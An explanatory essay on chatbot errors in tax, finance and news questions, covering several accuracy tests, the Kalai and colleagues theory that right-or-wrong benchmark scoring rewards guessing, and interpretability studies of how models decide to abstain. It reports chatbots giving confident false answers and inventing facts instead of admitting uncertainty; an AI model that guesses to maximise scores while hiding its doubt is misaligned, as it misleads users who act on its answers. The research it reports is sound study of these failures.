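NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes a small test in which three staff members at the personal-finance site each put the same seven questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Three questions had one correct answer and came from an IRS practice quiz for enrolled agents, who are licensed to represent taxpayers. The other four asked for advice or estimates for a fictional person. The chatbots got a lot right, especially when the answer was clear-cut, but they made assumptions about the person asking. They also gave inconsistent answers when the testers repeated a question, which someone who asks only once would not see.

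A test on the blog The Finance Buff probably shows chatbots giving outdated answers. The blogger gave the free versions of four chatbots the same calculation for the 2026 tax year. His own calculator put the tax at $1,640. Claude, Gemini and Grok answered $1,910, and ChatGPT answered $325. The fictional taxpayer had given $1,500 in cash to charity, and a new rule let her deduct $1,000 of it without itemising (listing deductions individually instead of taking the standard amount). The blogger thinks the chatbots were applying the old rule, under which she could deduct nothing.

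The three matching answers support his explanation, since unrelated arithmetic mistakes would rarely produce the same dollar amount. ChatGPT's $325 needs a different explanation. A chatbot that retrieved the current rule could avoid the $270 overstatement, though official pages can also mislead. Julie Siegel, a former Treasury official, gave CBS News the example of an IRS form headed "No tax on overtime", which might lead a model to conclude that overtime pay is entirely tax-free.

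Press reports also cite a study from Loyola University Chicago in which, according to Shibu, chatbots answered "a simple tax question" incorrectly two-thirds of the time. The figure probably comes from *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025), a Loyola paper that reports a success rate of 33 percent. If so, the press version is badly misleading. The researchers tested one model, GPT-4o, on one case, which they chose because the wording of the law supports two answers.

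The case concerns the tax on profit from selling a home. A married couple who meet certain conditions can exclude up to $500,000 of the profit from tax, and a couple who have to move early may get a reduced exclusion. The husband had owned and lived in his house since 1996. He married in January 1999, his wife moved in, and a year later a change in her job led him to sell. Under one reading of the statute, the couple's exclusion starts from the joint limit of $500,000. Under the other, each spouse has a separate limit, so he gets the full $250,000 and she gets half of that because she had lived there for one year instead of the required two, for a total of $375,000.

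GPT-4o passed only if it noticed that the statute was inconsistent. It did so under one of three prompting strategies, which is where the 33 percent comes from. Yadamsuren and colleagues then added a version of the rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic, and the result was again one in three. They mention in a footnote that IRS regulations have since settled the matter in favour of the separate limits. A chatbot that answered "$375,000" without noting the inconsistency would therefore have given the couple the correct limit but failed the test. The study is about finding flaws in legislation, so it can't show how often chatbots get simple tax questions wrong.

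In *Transitioning Tax Law into Computational Systems*, Yadamsuren writes that when a user asks about the home-sale rule again in slightly different words, a chatbot may change its answer from full eligibility to a partial exclusion, or add an exception it had not mentioned before. She doesn't report how often this happens. In her own system, a language model only turns the taxpayer's situation into structured data, and fixed rules decide the outcome. She reports that the system gave correct results in all 77 scenarios.

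Chatbots look better on a larger set of tax questions. On 1 September 2026, Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first on *TaxEval v2* (2026), a test by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, with 80.38 percent. Vals AI has since archived the test. The best model still missed about a fifth of the marks, but that is far below an error rate of two-thirds.

### When an incomplete answer counts as wrong

The largest recent test on money questions also had one of the strictest marking rules. In July 2026 Saturn, a British company that builds software for financial advisers, commissioned a study of 18 widely used models. According to Mint, an experienced paraplanner (someone who does the research behind an adviser's recommendations) tested them on 121 real-world questions. Each model answered each question five times, for a total of 10,890 answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it included every number, deadline,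 rule and warning that a qualified adviser would treat as essential.

Under that rule, the 17 current models were accurate 43 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 54 percent on simple questions and 12 percent on harder ones with several steps. Paid models were accurate about 51 percent of the time and free ones 37 percent.

Whether an answer counts as a failure can depend heavily on the marking rule. For example, one free model failed when asked which debts to pay off first. It recommended those with the highest interest rates but did not mention that in the UK, unpaid rent or council tax (a local tax on homes) can have far worse consequences than a credit-card balance.

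Suppose a tenant owes £1,500 on a credit card at 25 percent interest, £900 in rent and £400 in council tax. A chatbot tells her to pay the credit card first because that will save her the most interest. The reason is true, but the answer leaves out an essential warning, so it is wrong under Saturn's rule. It would be right under a rule that penalises only false statements. If the marker gave partial credit for each of ten required points, an answer that missed only the warning would score 90 percent.

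The strict rule is the most sensible way to mark the answer for this tenant, since she could lose her home by following the advice. The same answer is good advice for somebody whose only debts are two credit cards, and the missing warning does not matter there. A marker who always requires the warning will fail the answer in both cases.

The other 57 percent of answers were wrong or incomplete, and Mint does not divide them further, so Saturn's headline figure does not show how many answers contained a falsehood. About 34 percent of all answers were false if four in ten of those 57 percent merely left something out, and about 11 percent if eight in ten did.

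Some answers were certainly false. One told a student that her loan repayments would stop if she left the UK permanently. Another gave pension advice that would have exposed the customer to a tax charge of up to £17,500. Mint adds that the models rarely signalled any doubt, so readers could not tell from the tone which answers were false. Saturn sells to financial advisers, so it benefits if people conclude that a chatbot is no substitute for one. This does not make its marking wrong, but it did judge the answers as an adviser would judge another adviser's work.

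In *Can AI replace financial advice?*, the British consumer group Which? used a much more lenient scale. Its researchers put 15 common personal finance questions, chosen from search trends, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity. They gave up to 20 marks each for accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility, so an answer with no marks for accuracy could still score 80 out of 100. Such an answer would probably lose marks for usefulness too, but a high total still doesn't guarantee that the facts are right. Which? also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells its own money guidance by subscription.

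The easiest way to measure the effect of the scoring rule is to score the same answers under two rules. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) does this for 193 research questions, most of them about corporate tax. Experts listed the points required for each question, 23.6 on average, and marked about 40 percent of them as essential. Under the main score, an answer earns partial credit for the weighted share of points it covers, loses up to 30 percent of that credit if its citations don't lead to real and authoritative documents, and gets zero if it misses any essential point. A second score counts only the answers that cover every point.

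Claude Fable 5.1 leads on both measures, with 77.64 percent on the first and 49.22 percent on the second. The gap between the two measures is at least 26 percentage points for all 18 models and reaches 43 for some. GPT-6 Astra gave the shortest answers and had the lowest share of complete answers, 20.7 percent. Vals AI considers this consistent with the model leaving out required points rather than getting them wrong.

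The rule on essential points can be harsh. One published question asks whether a tax credit that a partner receives through a partnership is fully refundable in New York and in California. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero, and eleven of those twelve missed the same essential point, which was how New York treats a partner who receives such credits from more than one business. The question does not mention such a partner. A professional might well want the point covered, but a zero does not imply that the model got the main question wrong. Also, a language model marks the answers, so some of the scores may be wrong.

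### Fires, missiles and fake photographs

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact has tested chatbots on false claims then circulating. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking, the kind an ordinary reader might ask. They put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT shortly before publishing their article, and again after publication. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months.

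Several of the errors concerned emergencies, when people may need accurate information quickly. Two Gemini models and Grok identified a video of a gas explosion in Russia as a large fire in Belfast. Grok misidentified footage of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT said the same footage showed a named street in Tel Aviv. A resident of either city could have acted on such an answer. The reporters asked neutral questions, so they had not pushed the chatbots toward these answers.

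Full Fact's count of 39 errors is hard to interpret as a measure of reliability. Full Fact does not say how many answers it collected, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. It also took its questions from claims that had already fooled people or seemed likely to, which makes them harder than ordinary questions about the news. Many of the 39 entries name more than one model. For example, three models called a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window real, and the list counts this as one error. Counting each model's mistake separately gives more than 60.

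Publishing a correction helped in some cases. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair photograph got it right afterwards. But two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had not tested ChatGPT as consumers use it, because it reached the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets other software send questions to the model. The objection is fair, since a company can give its consumer app different instructions, search tools and model versions from those a developer gets by default. Full Fact acknowledges that it cannot tell which versions people are using in the apps. The error rate in the app could be higher or lower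 than the one Full Fact measured through the API.

OpenAI also objected that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. This might explain many of the mistakes, since a model that cannot open a link cannot examine the picture. It would not excuse them, because a model that cannot see the picture should decline to answer. ChatGPT instead gave the street in Tel Aviv, the Israeli news outlet and the date.

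Google made a similar complaint, that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel. Two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation. The third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was from the generation which Full Fact describes as Google's most recent, and it also made several of the errors on the list, including the one about Belfast. Google added that its website consistently debunked the same claims when its staff tried them. But the staff tried them after Full Fact had contacted the company, when Full Fact's corrections were already online for a chatbot to find. The retest therefore could not show what answer a user would have got from the website on the day a rumour began to spread. X did not respond to questions about Grok.

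### The IRS's own chatbots

A chatbot can also mislead people without inventing anything. The IRS's automated chatbots, which date from 2021 and gave predefined answers in 2024, are an example. In June 2026, *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*, an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), examined them and also found the agency's performance data unreliable.

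The auditors found 29 replies that gave too little information in the chatbot for people who owe overdue tax, and 44 keywords or questions that it did not handle adequately, Cohn reports. TIGTA (2026) recommended that the IRS repair broken links, improve the inadequate replies and expand the list of words the chatbot recognises. TIGTA also found that users of the Spanish version could not type in keywords or questions, and recommended letting them do so.

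Such faults can do the same harm as a false answer. Someone who receives a tax demand might ask how to pay in instalments, get a general reply with a dead link, and miss the deadline while she looks for the right page. Because the reply said nothing untrue, it would pass a test that counted only false statements, but it would fail under Saturn's rule.

Despite the criticisms in its audit, TIGTA judged the service good overall, FedScoop reports. The unreliable data included a report that showed one employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allows no more than three. The IRS accepted that the figure was wrong.

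Replies written in advance are easier to test, because an auditor can read all of them, list the bad ones and check later that somebody has rewritten them. A chatbot built on a language model composes a new answer each time, so testers can only sample its answers. It may answer a question correctly five times and still give a false answer on the sixth.

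## Theory: why training produces guesses

A language model can produce false statements even if it has learned only from true ones. Kalai and colleagues proved a version of this claim in 2025, and argued that the tests developers use after training encourage models to keep guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, revises the argument, with the same main theorems and a new experiment. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which may welcome an explanation that blames tests used across the whole industry, so the claim about tests needs more scrutiny than the mathematics, which anyone can check.

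### Generating statements and classifying them

The proof connects two tasks, generating statements and sorting given statements into valid ones and errors. Generating is in a sense harder, because a model that writes only valid statements has implicitly judged every candidate. Kalai and colleagues turn any language model into a classifier, a program that does the sorting, and show that if the classifier does badly enough, the model must also generate errors. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

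The setting is a finite collection of plausible statements, of which |V| are valid and |E| are errors. The training text contains only valid statements. The pretrained model assigns a probability to every statement in the collection, and err is the probability that it generates an error.

The classifier takes a test in which half of the items come from the source of the training text and the other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. It looks up the probability that the model gives to each item. If that is above 1/|E|, the classifier calls the item valid, and otherwise it calls it an error. The share of items that it gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". For any model,

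err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrow sense. The model gives some statements a probability above 1/|E|, and δ is the difference between those statements' total share of the source text and their total share of the model's output.

Suppose, for example, that the source mentions the birthdays of ten people equally often, and that the model has learned eight of them but has no information about the other two. With 365 possible dates for each person, there are ten valid statements and 3,640 errors. A model that predicts the source well will make statements about the two unknown birthdays a fifth of the time, with every date equally likely. Each of those statements has a probability of 1/3,650, just below the threshold of 1/3,640, so the classifier classifies them all as errors, including the two that are true. Those two make up a fifth of the valid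 half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The eight learned birthdays make up 80 percent of both the source and the model's output, so δ is zero. The bound is 0.2 − 10/3,640, or 19.7 percent, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9 percent.

The bound holds because the classifier's mistakes correspond to errors in what the model generates. If the classifier labels a false statement valid, the model must have given that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test, which gives the factor of 2.

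The classifier can also reject a true statement, as it did with the two birthdays. This happens when the model gives very little probability to a statement that appears in the source. If the model is calibrated, low-probability statements make up the same share of its output as of the source text, to within δ. True statements in this group can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the group must be false. In the example, a fifth of the model's output falls below the threshold, and the two true birthdays there account for less than a tenth of one percent.

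|V|/|E| is tiny for birthdays, but it is 1 for a yes-or-no question such as "Has my refund arrived?", which has one right answer and one wrong one, so the bound falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions of this kind and extend the main bound to models that answer prompts.

### Why a classifier fails

Researchers have studied classifier errors for decades, and the reduction lets their explanations apply to language models. Some errors occur because the model is the wrong type for the task. A trigram model, a kind common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two words before it. If it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", the last two words are "out of" in both cases. It must therefore give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences, and the same is true of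 "his mind". At least half of its completions of these sentences will be wrong, however much text it was trained on.

DeepSeek-V3's wrong counts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" have a similar cause. The model receives the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and reaches the right answer. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors came from DeepSeek-V3 itself rather than its training text, assuming that both models learned from similar text.

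They list other causes of error that also affect ordinary classifiers. No program can quickly decrypt a well-encrypted message, so a model that offers a decryption is likely to be wrong. A question unlike anything in the training text, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead, may mislead some models. Birthdays are difficult because nothing else about a person predicts the date.

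### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already derived a bound for facts that follow no pattern. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that predicts such sentences well is useful for suggesting words as people type on a phone, such as "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same model generates sentences about people's lunches, most will be false, because there are far more possible lunches than real ones.

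The paper estimates how often a model will face a fact it never saw in training, using a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If one fact is picked at random from the training text, the chance that it appears nowhere else in the text equals the share of facts that appear once, called the singleton rate. The next fact from the same source is in almost the same position, so the singleton rate also estimates the chance that the model has never seen it.

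Kalai and colleagues give an example in which 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text. About 20 percent of the birthdays that come up later will then be missing from the text, so a pretrained model should err on at least about 20 percent of birthdays. The errors need not involve the people whose birthdays appeared once, since the model may have memorised all of those. The share of facts that appear once, called the singleton rate, matters because it indicates how much the text leaves out.

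The exact bound has several small corrections. Let sr be the singleton rate, N the number of training examples, and |E| the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. Then, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20 percent and δ at zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 percent for a million training examples and 18 percent for a hundred million. "At least 20 percent" is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is close to the best possible. A calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the possible answers to everything else will have an error rate close to the singleton rate.

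The 2025 theorem covers prompts and "I don't know" answers, which the earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala did not. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

Invented references to books and articles do not fit the singleton explanation. A published article usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page, library indexes and the reference lists of other articles. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, yet chatbots are notorious for it. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else it has to learn. A model can thus give wrong answers even when the singleton rate is low.

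The date of one taxpayer's refund is an extreme case of an arbitrary fact, because no general rule determines it and public text will hardly ever record it. A local tax office's telephone number is also arbitrary, and may appear on only one page. A model also could not deduce from other facts that refunds usually take three weeks, but so many pages repeat this that the model can learn it as it learns the capital of France.

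The tax due on an income follows a rule, so a model that has learned the rule can apply it to an income that no document mentions. The singleton rate does not apply to such questions. Claude Opus 4's $3 error on one return came from applying the wrong rule, and memorising more individual tax bills would not have corrected it.

Retrieval lets software check a chatbot's answers about arbitrary facts against a source. If the chatbot has the IRS's page, for example, the software can reject any answer that contradicts the page. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no clear statistical argument that a model must misstate a document it has been given. Chatbots can still make such errors, but the singleton bound does not explain them.

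### What the bound assumes

The assumption that training text is error-free favours the model, because real text contains falsehoods such as the rumoured $1,390 deposit. Kalai and colleagues expect such text to cause more errors but give no formula for how many. Their theorem explains why a model invents a refund date much better than why it repeats a rumour.

Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text would not solve the problem. The bound in the 2025 theorem holds however many of them the text contains. A calibrated model produces "I don't know" about as often as the writers of the text did, but those writers were reporting gaps in their own knowledge. A model that imitates an accountant's confident sentence about a client's refund lacks the information she had about the date.

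The argument depends more heavily on calibration. Pretraining rewards the model for giving high probability to text that occurs. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 80 percent of the source but 90 percent of the model's output. Scaling their probabilities down a little, and the others up, would improve the model's predictions. Training should already have made such a simple adjustment, so δ should be small. This is a good reason to expect calibration, but it assumes that the model can represent the adjustment and that training finds it.

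Kalai and colleagues support the assumption with a chart that OpenAI published for GPT-4, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated and the post-trained model was less so. But the chart comes from multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala, who also reprint it, point out that their theorem uses a different kind of calibration.

A model that abstains can avoid errors without violating the bound. In the example of the ten birthdays, suppose the model says "I don't know" 20 percent of the time instead of guessing the two unknown dates, and so makes no errors. "I don't know" counts as valid but never occurs in the source, so δ rises from zero to 0.2. This cancels the 0.2 from the classifier's mistakes, and the bound drops just below zero.

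Such a model predicts its training text badly, because that text does state the missing birthdays. Pretraining therefore works against such a model, but post-training can still produce one. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model which does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Users have no reason to mind, because δ measures how the model's output compares with its training text, and the taxpayer wants an accurate answer about her refund whether or not it resembles that text. Even when δ is large, the model could still give her an honest estimate of its confidence.

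### Why post-training leaves the guesses in place

Chatbots still guess after post-training. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

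Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. Suppose a test asks what day a taxpayer's refund will arrive, and the model's best guess has a 10 percent chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the guess earns 0.10 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing would still score higher on average even if the chance of being right were one in a million.

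A penalty for errors can reverse this. Under the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, the instructions state a confidence threshold t, and the marker deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points. The guess then earns 0.10 × 1 − 0.90 × 3 = −2.6 points on average, and "I don't know" still earns 0. (The 2025 paper misprints this deduction as 2, while the *Nature* version has 3.)

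Under the formula, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. If p is that chance, answering scores p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) on average. This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So at t = 0.75, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

A marker can create the same incentive by giving t points for "I don't know" and nothing for an error. The refund guess then earns 0.10 points on average, while abstaining earns 0.75. Some exams for people have used such penalties or partial credit, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT.

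It is important to tell the model the threshold because some errors do more harm than others. A wrong expansion of an acronym is usually harmless, while an overestimate of how many people a lift can carry is not. If the test states its penalty for errors, one model can do well under any penalty by adjusting how readily it answers. With a hidden penalty, a bold model will do best under some penalties and a cautious one under others. But real users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A taxpayer who just asks when her refund will arrive has not told the chatbot how much harm a wrong date would do.

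### Do the tests really drive training?

The arithmetic shows that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing. Whether this is why chatbots guess depends on how companies develop them. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used by influential leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful answer gets 3 or 4, and a fair answer with some factual errors can get 5 or 6. Google and OpenAI have published their models' results on several of the ten.

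Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor one that makes far more errors. Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong on 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and only 20.8 percent wrong, because it abstained on most of the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but deducting a tenth of a point for each error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

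They then tested whether accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a simple remedy. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), but it also lowered their accuracy by between 3 and 13 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the remedy. But when the scoring deducted a point for each error, the remedy raised every model's score, and GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

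The experiment measures an incentive but does not show that developers follow it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, even though it scored below o4-mini on accuracy in this comparison. Kalai and colleagues also did not train any model under a new marking rule to see whether it guessed less. When they stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points in the question, all four models without the remedy still scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

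Leaderboards may also matter less than the scores a model receives during training. If the grader of a training task gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", the model gains by guessing, whatever public tests reward. Human raters who like confident answers could have a similar effect. The argument that guessing raises scores would still hold, but new leaderboards alone would not remove the incentive.

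Post-training may also improve abstention without changes to the benchmarks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) acknowledges this objection and cites honesty-focused training that did so. In reply, it cites a study in which training models to reason made their abstention 24 percent worse on average. The paper concludes that benchmark reform is "necessary, not sufficient". By its own standard, reform would no longer count as necessary if post-training alone brought the remaining error below 10 percent on a suitable test of abstention.

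That reply doesn't fully support the conclusion drawn from it. The 24 percent figure comes from two pairs of models, and it shows that one kind of training can make guessing worse. A different kind might still make guessing rare, even under the old benchmarks. The best-supported view is that right-or-wrong marking encourages guessing, but that nobody has yet measured how much of chatbots' guessing it causes.

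### Is hallucination unavoidable?

In 2024 Xu and colleagues used computability theory, the study of what computer programs can do in principle, to argue the stronger claim that no language model can avoid all hallucination. They define a hallucination as any disagreement between a computable model and a computable function that gives the true answers, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026).

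Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give a proof of this kind in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They number all the models on a list and all possible questions. They then define the true answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, and do the same for model 1 and question 1, and so on down the list. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. Making a model larger does not help if the larger model is also on the list, and neither does having one listed model check another.

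The proof shows that for any such list of models, someone can define a set of true answers on which every model makes errors. It does not show that every model must be wrong about the actual rules for refunds, because the true answers in the proof depend on what the models answer, and US tax law does not. The proof is also consistent with a program that answers any finite set of tax questions correctly by looking up known answers in a table.

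The proof also gives no error rate. Users might never catch an error from a chatbot that answers only one of infinitely many possible questions wrongly. Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model must be wrong infinitely often, but their printed proof contains a slip. It matches question k with model number "k mod (k + 1)", the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k. Each model is therefore still matched with only one question constructed to make it answer wrongly. Matching each model with infinitely many questions would repair the proof. Even then, infinitely many errors can be a tiny share of all answers, just as infinitely many whole numbers are multiples of a billion but only one in a billion whole numbers is.

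Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Mohsin and colleagues use this to show that a model that always answers yes or no to such questions must be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong only finitely often, a programmer could correct those errors with a table and so build the program that Turing proved impossible. This limit does not depend on an artificial definition of truth, but it does not apply to whether the IRS has sent a refund, which is a matter of record.

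Neither argument allows the model to avoid error by abstaining. In the proof with the numbered lists, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it differs from the true answer. In the one based on Turing's result, the model can answer only yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues do consider a model that refuses, but object that refusing "reveals incompleteness". That is a fair criticism of the model's usefulness, but refusing to answer doesn't amount to giving a false answer.

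Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a simple program. It has a calculator and a database of fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. On OpenAI's website, they add that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can decline to answer those. Kalai and Vempala had also warned that their own result does not make hallucination inevitable, despite the "must" in their title.

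The program in this reply avoids errors by answering very few questions, but a useful chatbot has to attempt far more. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work that found that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. How many valid answers a chatbot must give up to avoid errors depends on how well it can distinguish its guesses from its knowledge, and they also cite evidence that models have internal signals of their own uncertainty. When asked about the taxpayer's bank deposit, a chatbot can decline to answer without withholding useful information, because it cannot see her account.

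## Experiments inside the model: does it register that it does not know?

A chatbot can avoid guessing only if something in the model differs between the questions it can answer and the ones it can't. Researchers have found such differences in several models. In correlational studies, they measure something in the model or its answers and check whether it predicts errors. In interventions, they change the model's internal activity and see whether its answer changes. Only an intervention can show that the model uses a signal, because a signal can predict errors without affecting what the model writes.

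### Can a model predict its own right answers?

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran early tests at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters. In one test, the model answered a question, then the researchers showed it both the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "true" as its estimate of being right.

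Without worked examples, these estimates were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50 percent. With 20 examples they became reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the model rated above 50 percent were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the same question before it judged one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones. A model has trouble detecting its own mistakes because the wrong answers it gives are the ones it rates as plausible.

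In a second test, the model had to predict, before answering, whether it would be right. Kadavath and colleagues collected 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 of the 30 were right, the correct prediction for that question was two thirds. They added a small extra output to the model and trained it to predict the share of right answers from the question alone.

The researchers scored the predictions by how often the model ranked a question it usually got right above one it usually got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on programming and 0.62 on mathematical word problems. Its predicted percentages were also often badly off on the new tasks, usually too low.

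The model's predictions changed with the documents that the researchers supplied. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave itself an 18 percent chance of answering correctly. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the figure rose to 78 percent. A useful signal should rise like this when a chatbot retrieves the right page. But on the word problems, hints that led to a wrong answer partly fooled the model, so a false web page might raise its confidence too.

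Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the predictions reflect only how hard a question is for any model by comparing two models of equal size trained on different text. On questions that only the first model got right, its average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46 percent, compared with 41 percent on questions that only the second got right. The second model averaged 48 percent on the questions only it got right and 41 percent on those only the first got right. So the predictions contain some information about the particular model, but not much. For a question about a taxpayer's deposit date, a measure of difficulty would be enough, because the date is unavailable to every model that cannot see her account.

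All these results are correlational. The second test shows that a model contains information that, after training, can be used to predict its errors, but not that this information affects whether the model answers.

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) found that models often answer when they should abstain. The researchers asked openly available models to complete lists about made-up people, such as one that began "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura". Among the Pythia models, a family trained on identical text, invented facts accounted for about 15 percent of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30 percent from the larger ones. None of the models abstained, and the smaller ones invented fewer facts because they tended to repeat themselves instead.

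The test was harsh, because a request for 25 titles pushes a model to supply them, and the Pythia models had only been pretrained. But on other list questions, which had real answers, the models kept inventing facts even after Ivgi and colleagues showed them examples of abstaining.

### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal inside two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and confirmed their findings in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A model's activity at any point in a text is a long list of numbers that is almost impossible to read directly, so the team used a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that breaks the list down into a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features, and can often tell what a feature stands for from the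 text that activates it.

Researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature inside the model was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, and this held in all four categories. The "unknown" feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

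To test whether the features affect the answers, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. When they amplified the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost every question. When they altered the model so that it could no longer produce that feature, it declined far fewer than usual. Amplifying the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall. In one example, though, the model declined to answer a question about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, but invented facts about him with the feature amplified.

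They also found part of the reason. Some components of the model collect facts connected with a name and pass them to the place where the answer begins. These components drew less on unknown names than on known ones. Amplifying the "unknown" feature made them draw less even on a known name, so the feature both encourages a refusal and interferes with recalling facts.

This is good evidence that the features can control whether the model answers, but weaker evidence of how much they control it in ordinary use, because the researchers added patterns about twice as strong as the model's entire normal activity at that point. The effects were also smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

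Another of their results is only correlational. They found a feature that was active just before the answer and predicted errors on questions the model did not decline. Given a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, the feature ranks them correctly about 73 percent of the time. It also responds to sentences saying that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it seems to represent missing information in general, but the model still gave the wrong answers.

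Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model that Anthropic released in October 2024, by mapping which features strengthen or weaken others. The model starts with a tendency to decline, because the user-assistant conversation format alone activates "can't answer" features. A personal name activates "unknown name" features, which add to this tendency.

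A familiar name suppresses that tendency. When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names and known answers became active and weakened the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When it was asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

The tendency to decline seems to come from post-training. When Lindsey and colleagues removed the conversation format and gave the same model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball", the kind of guess that pretraining encourages.

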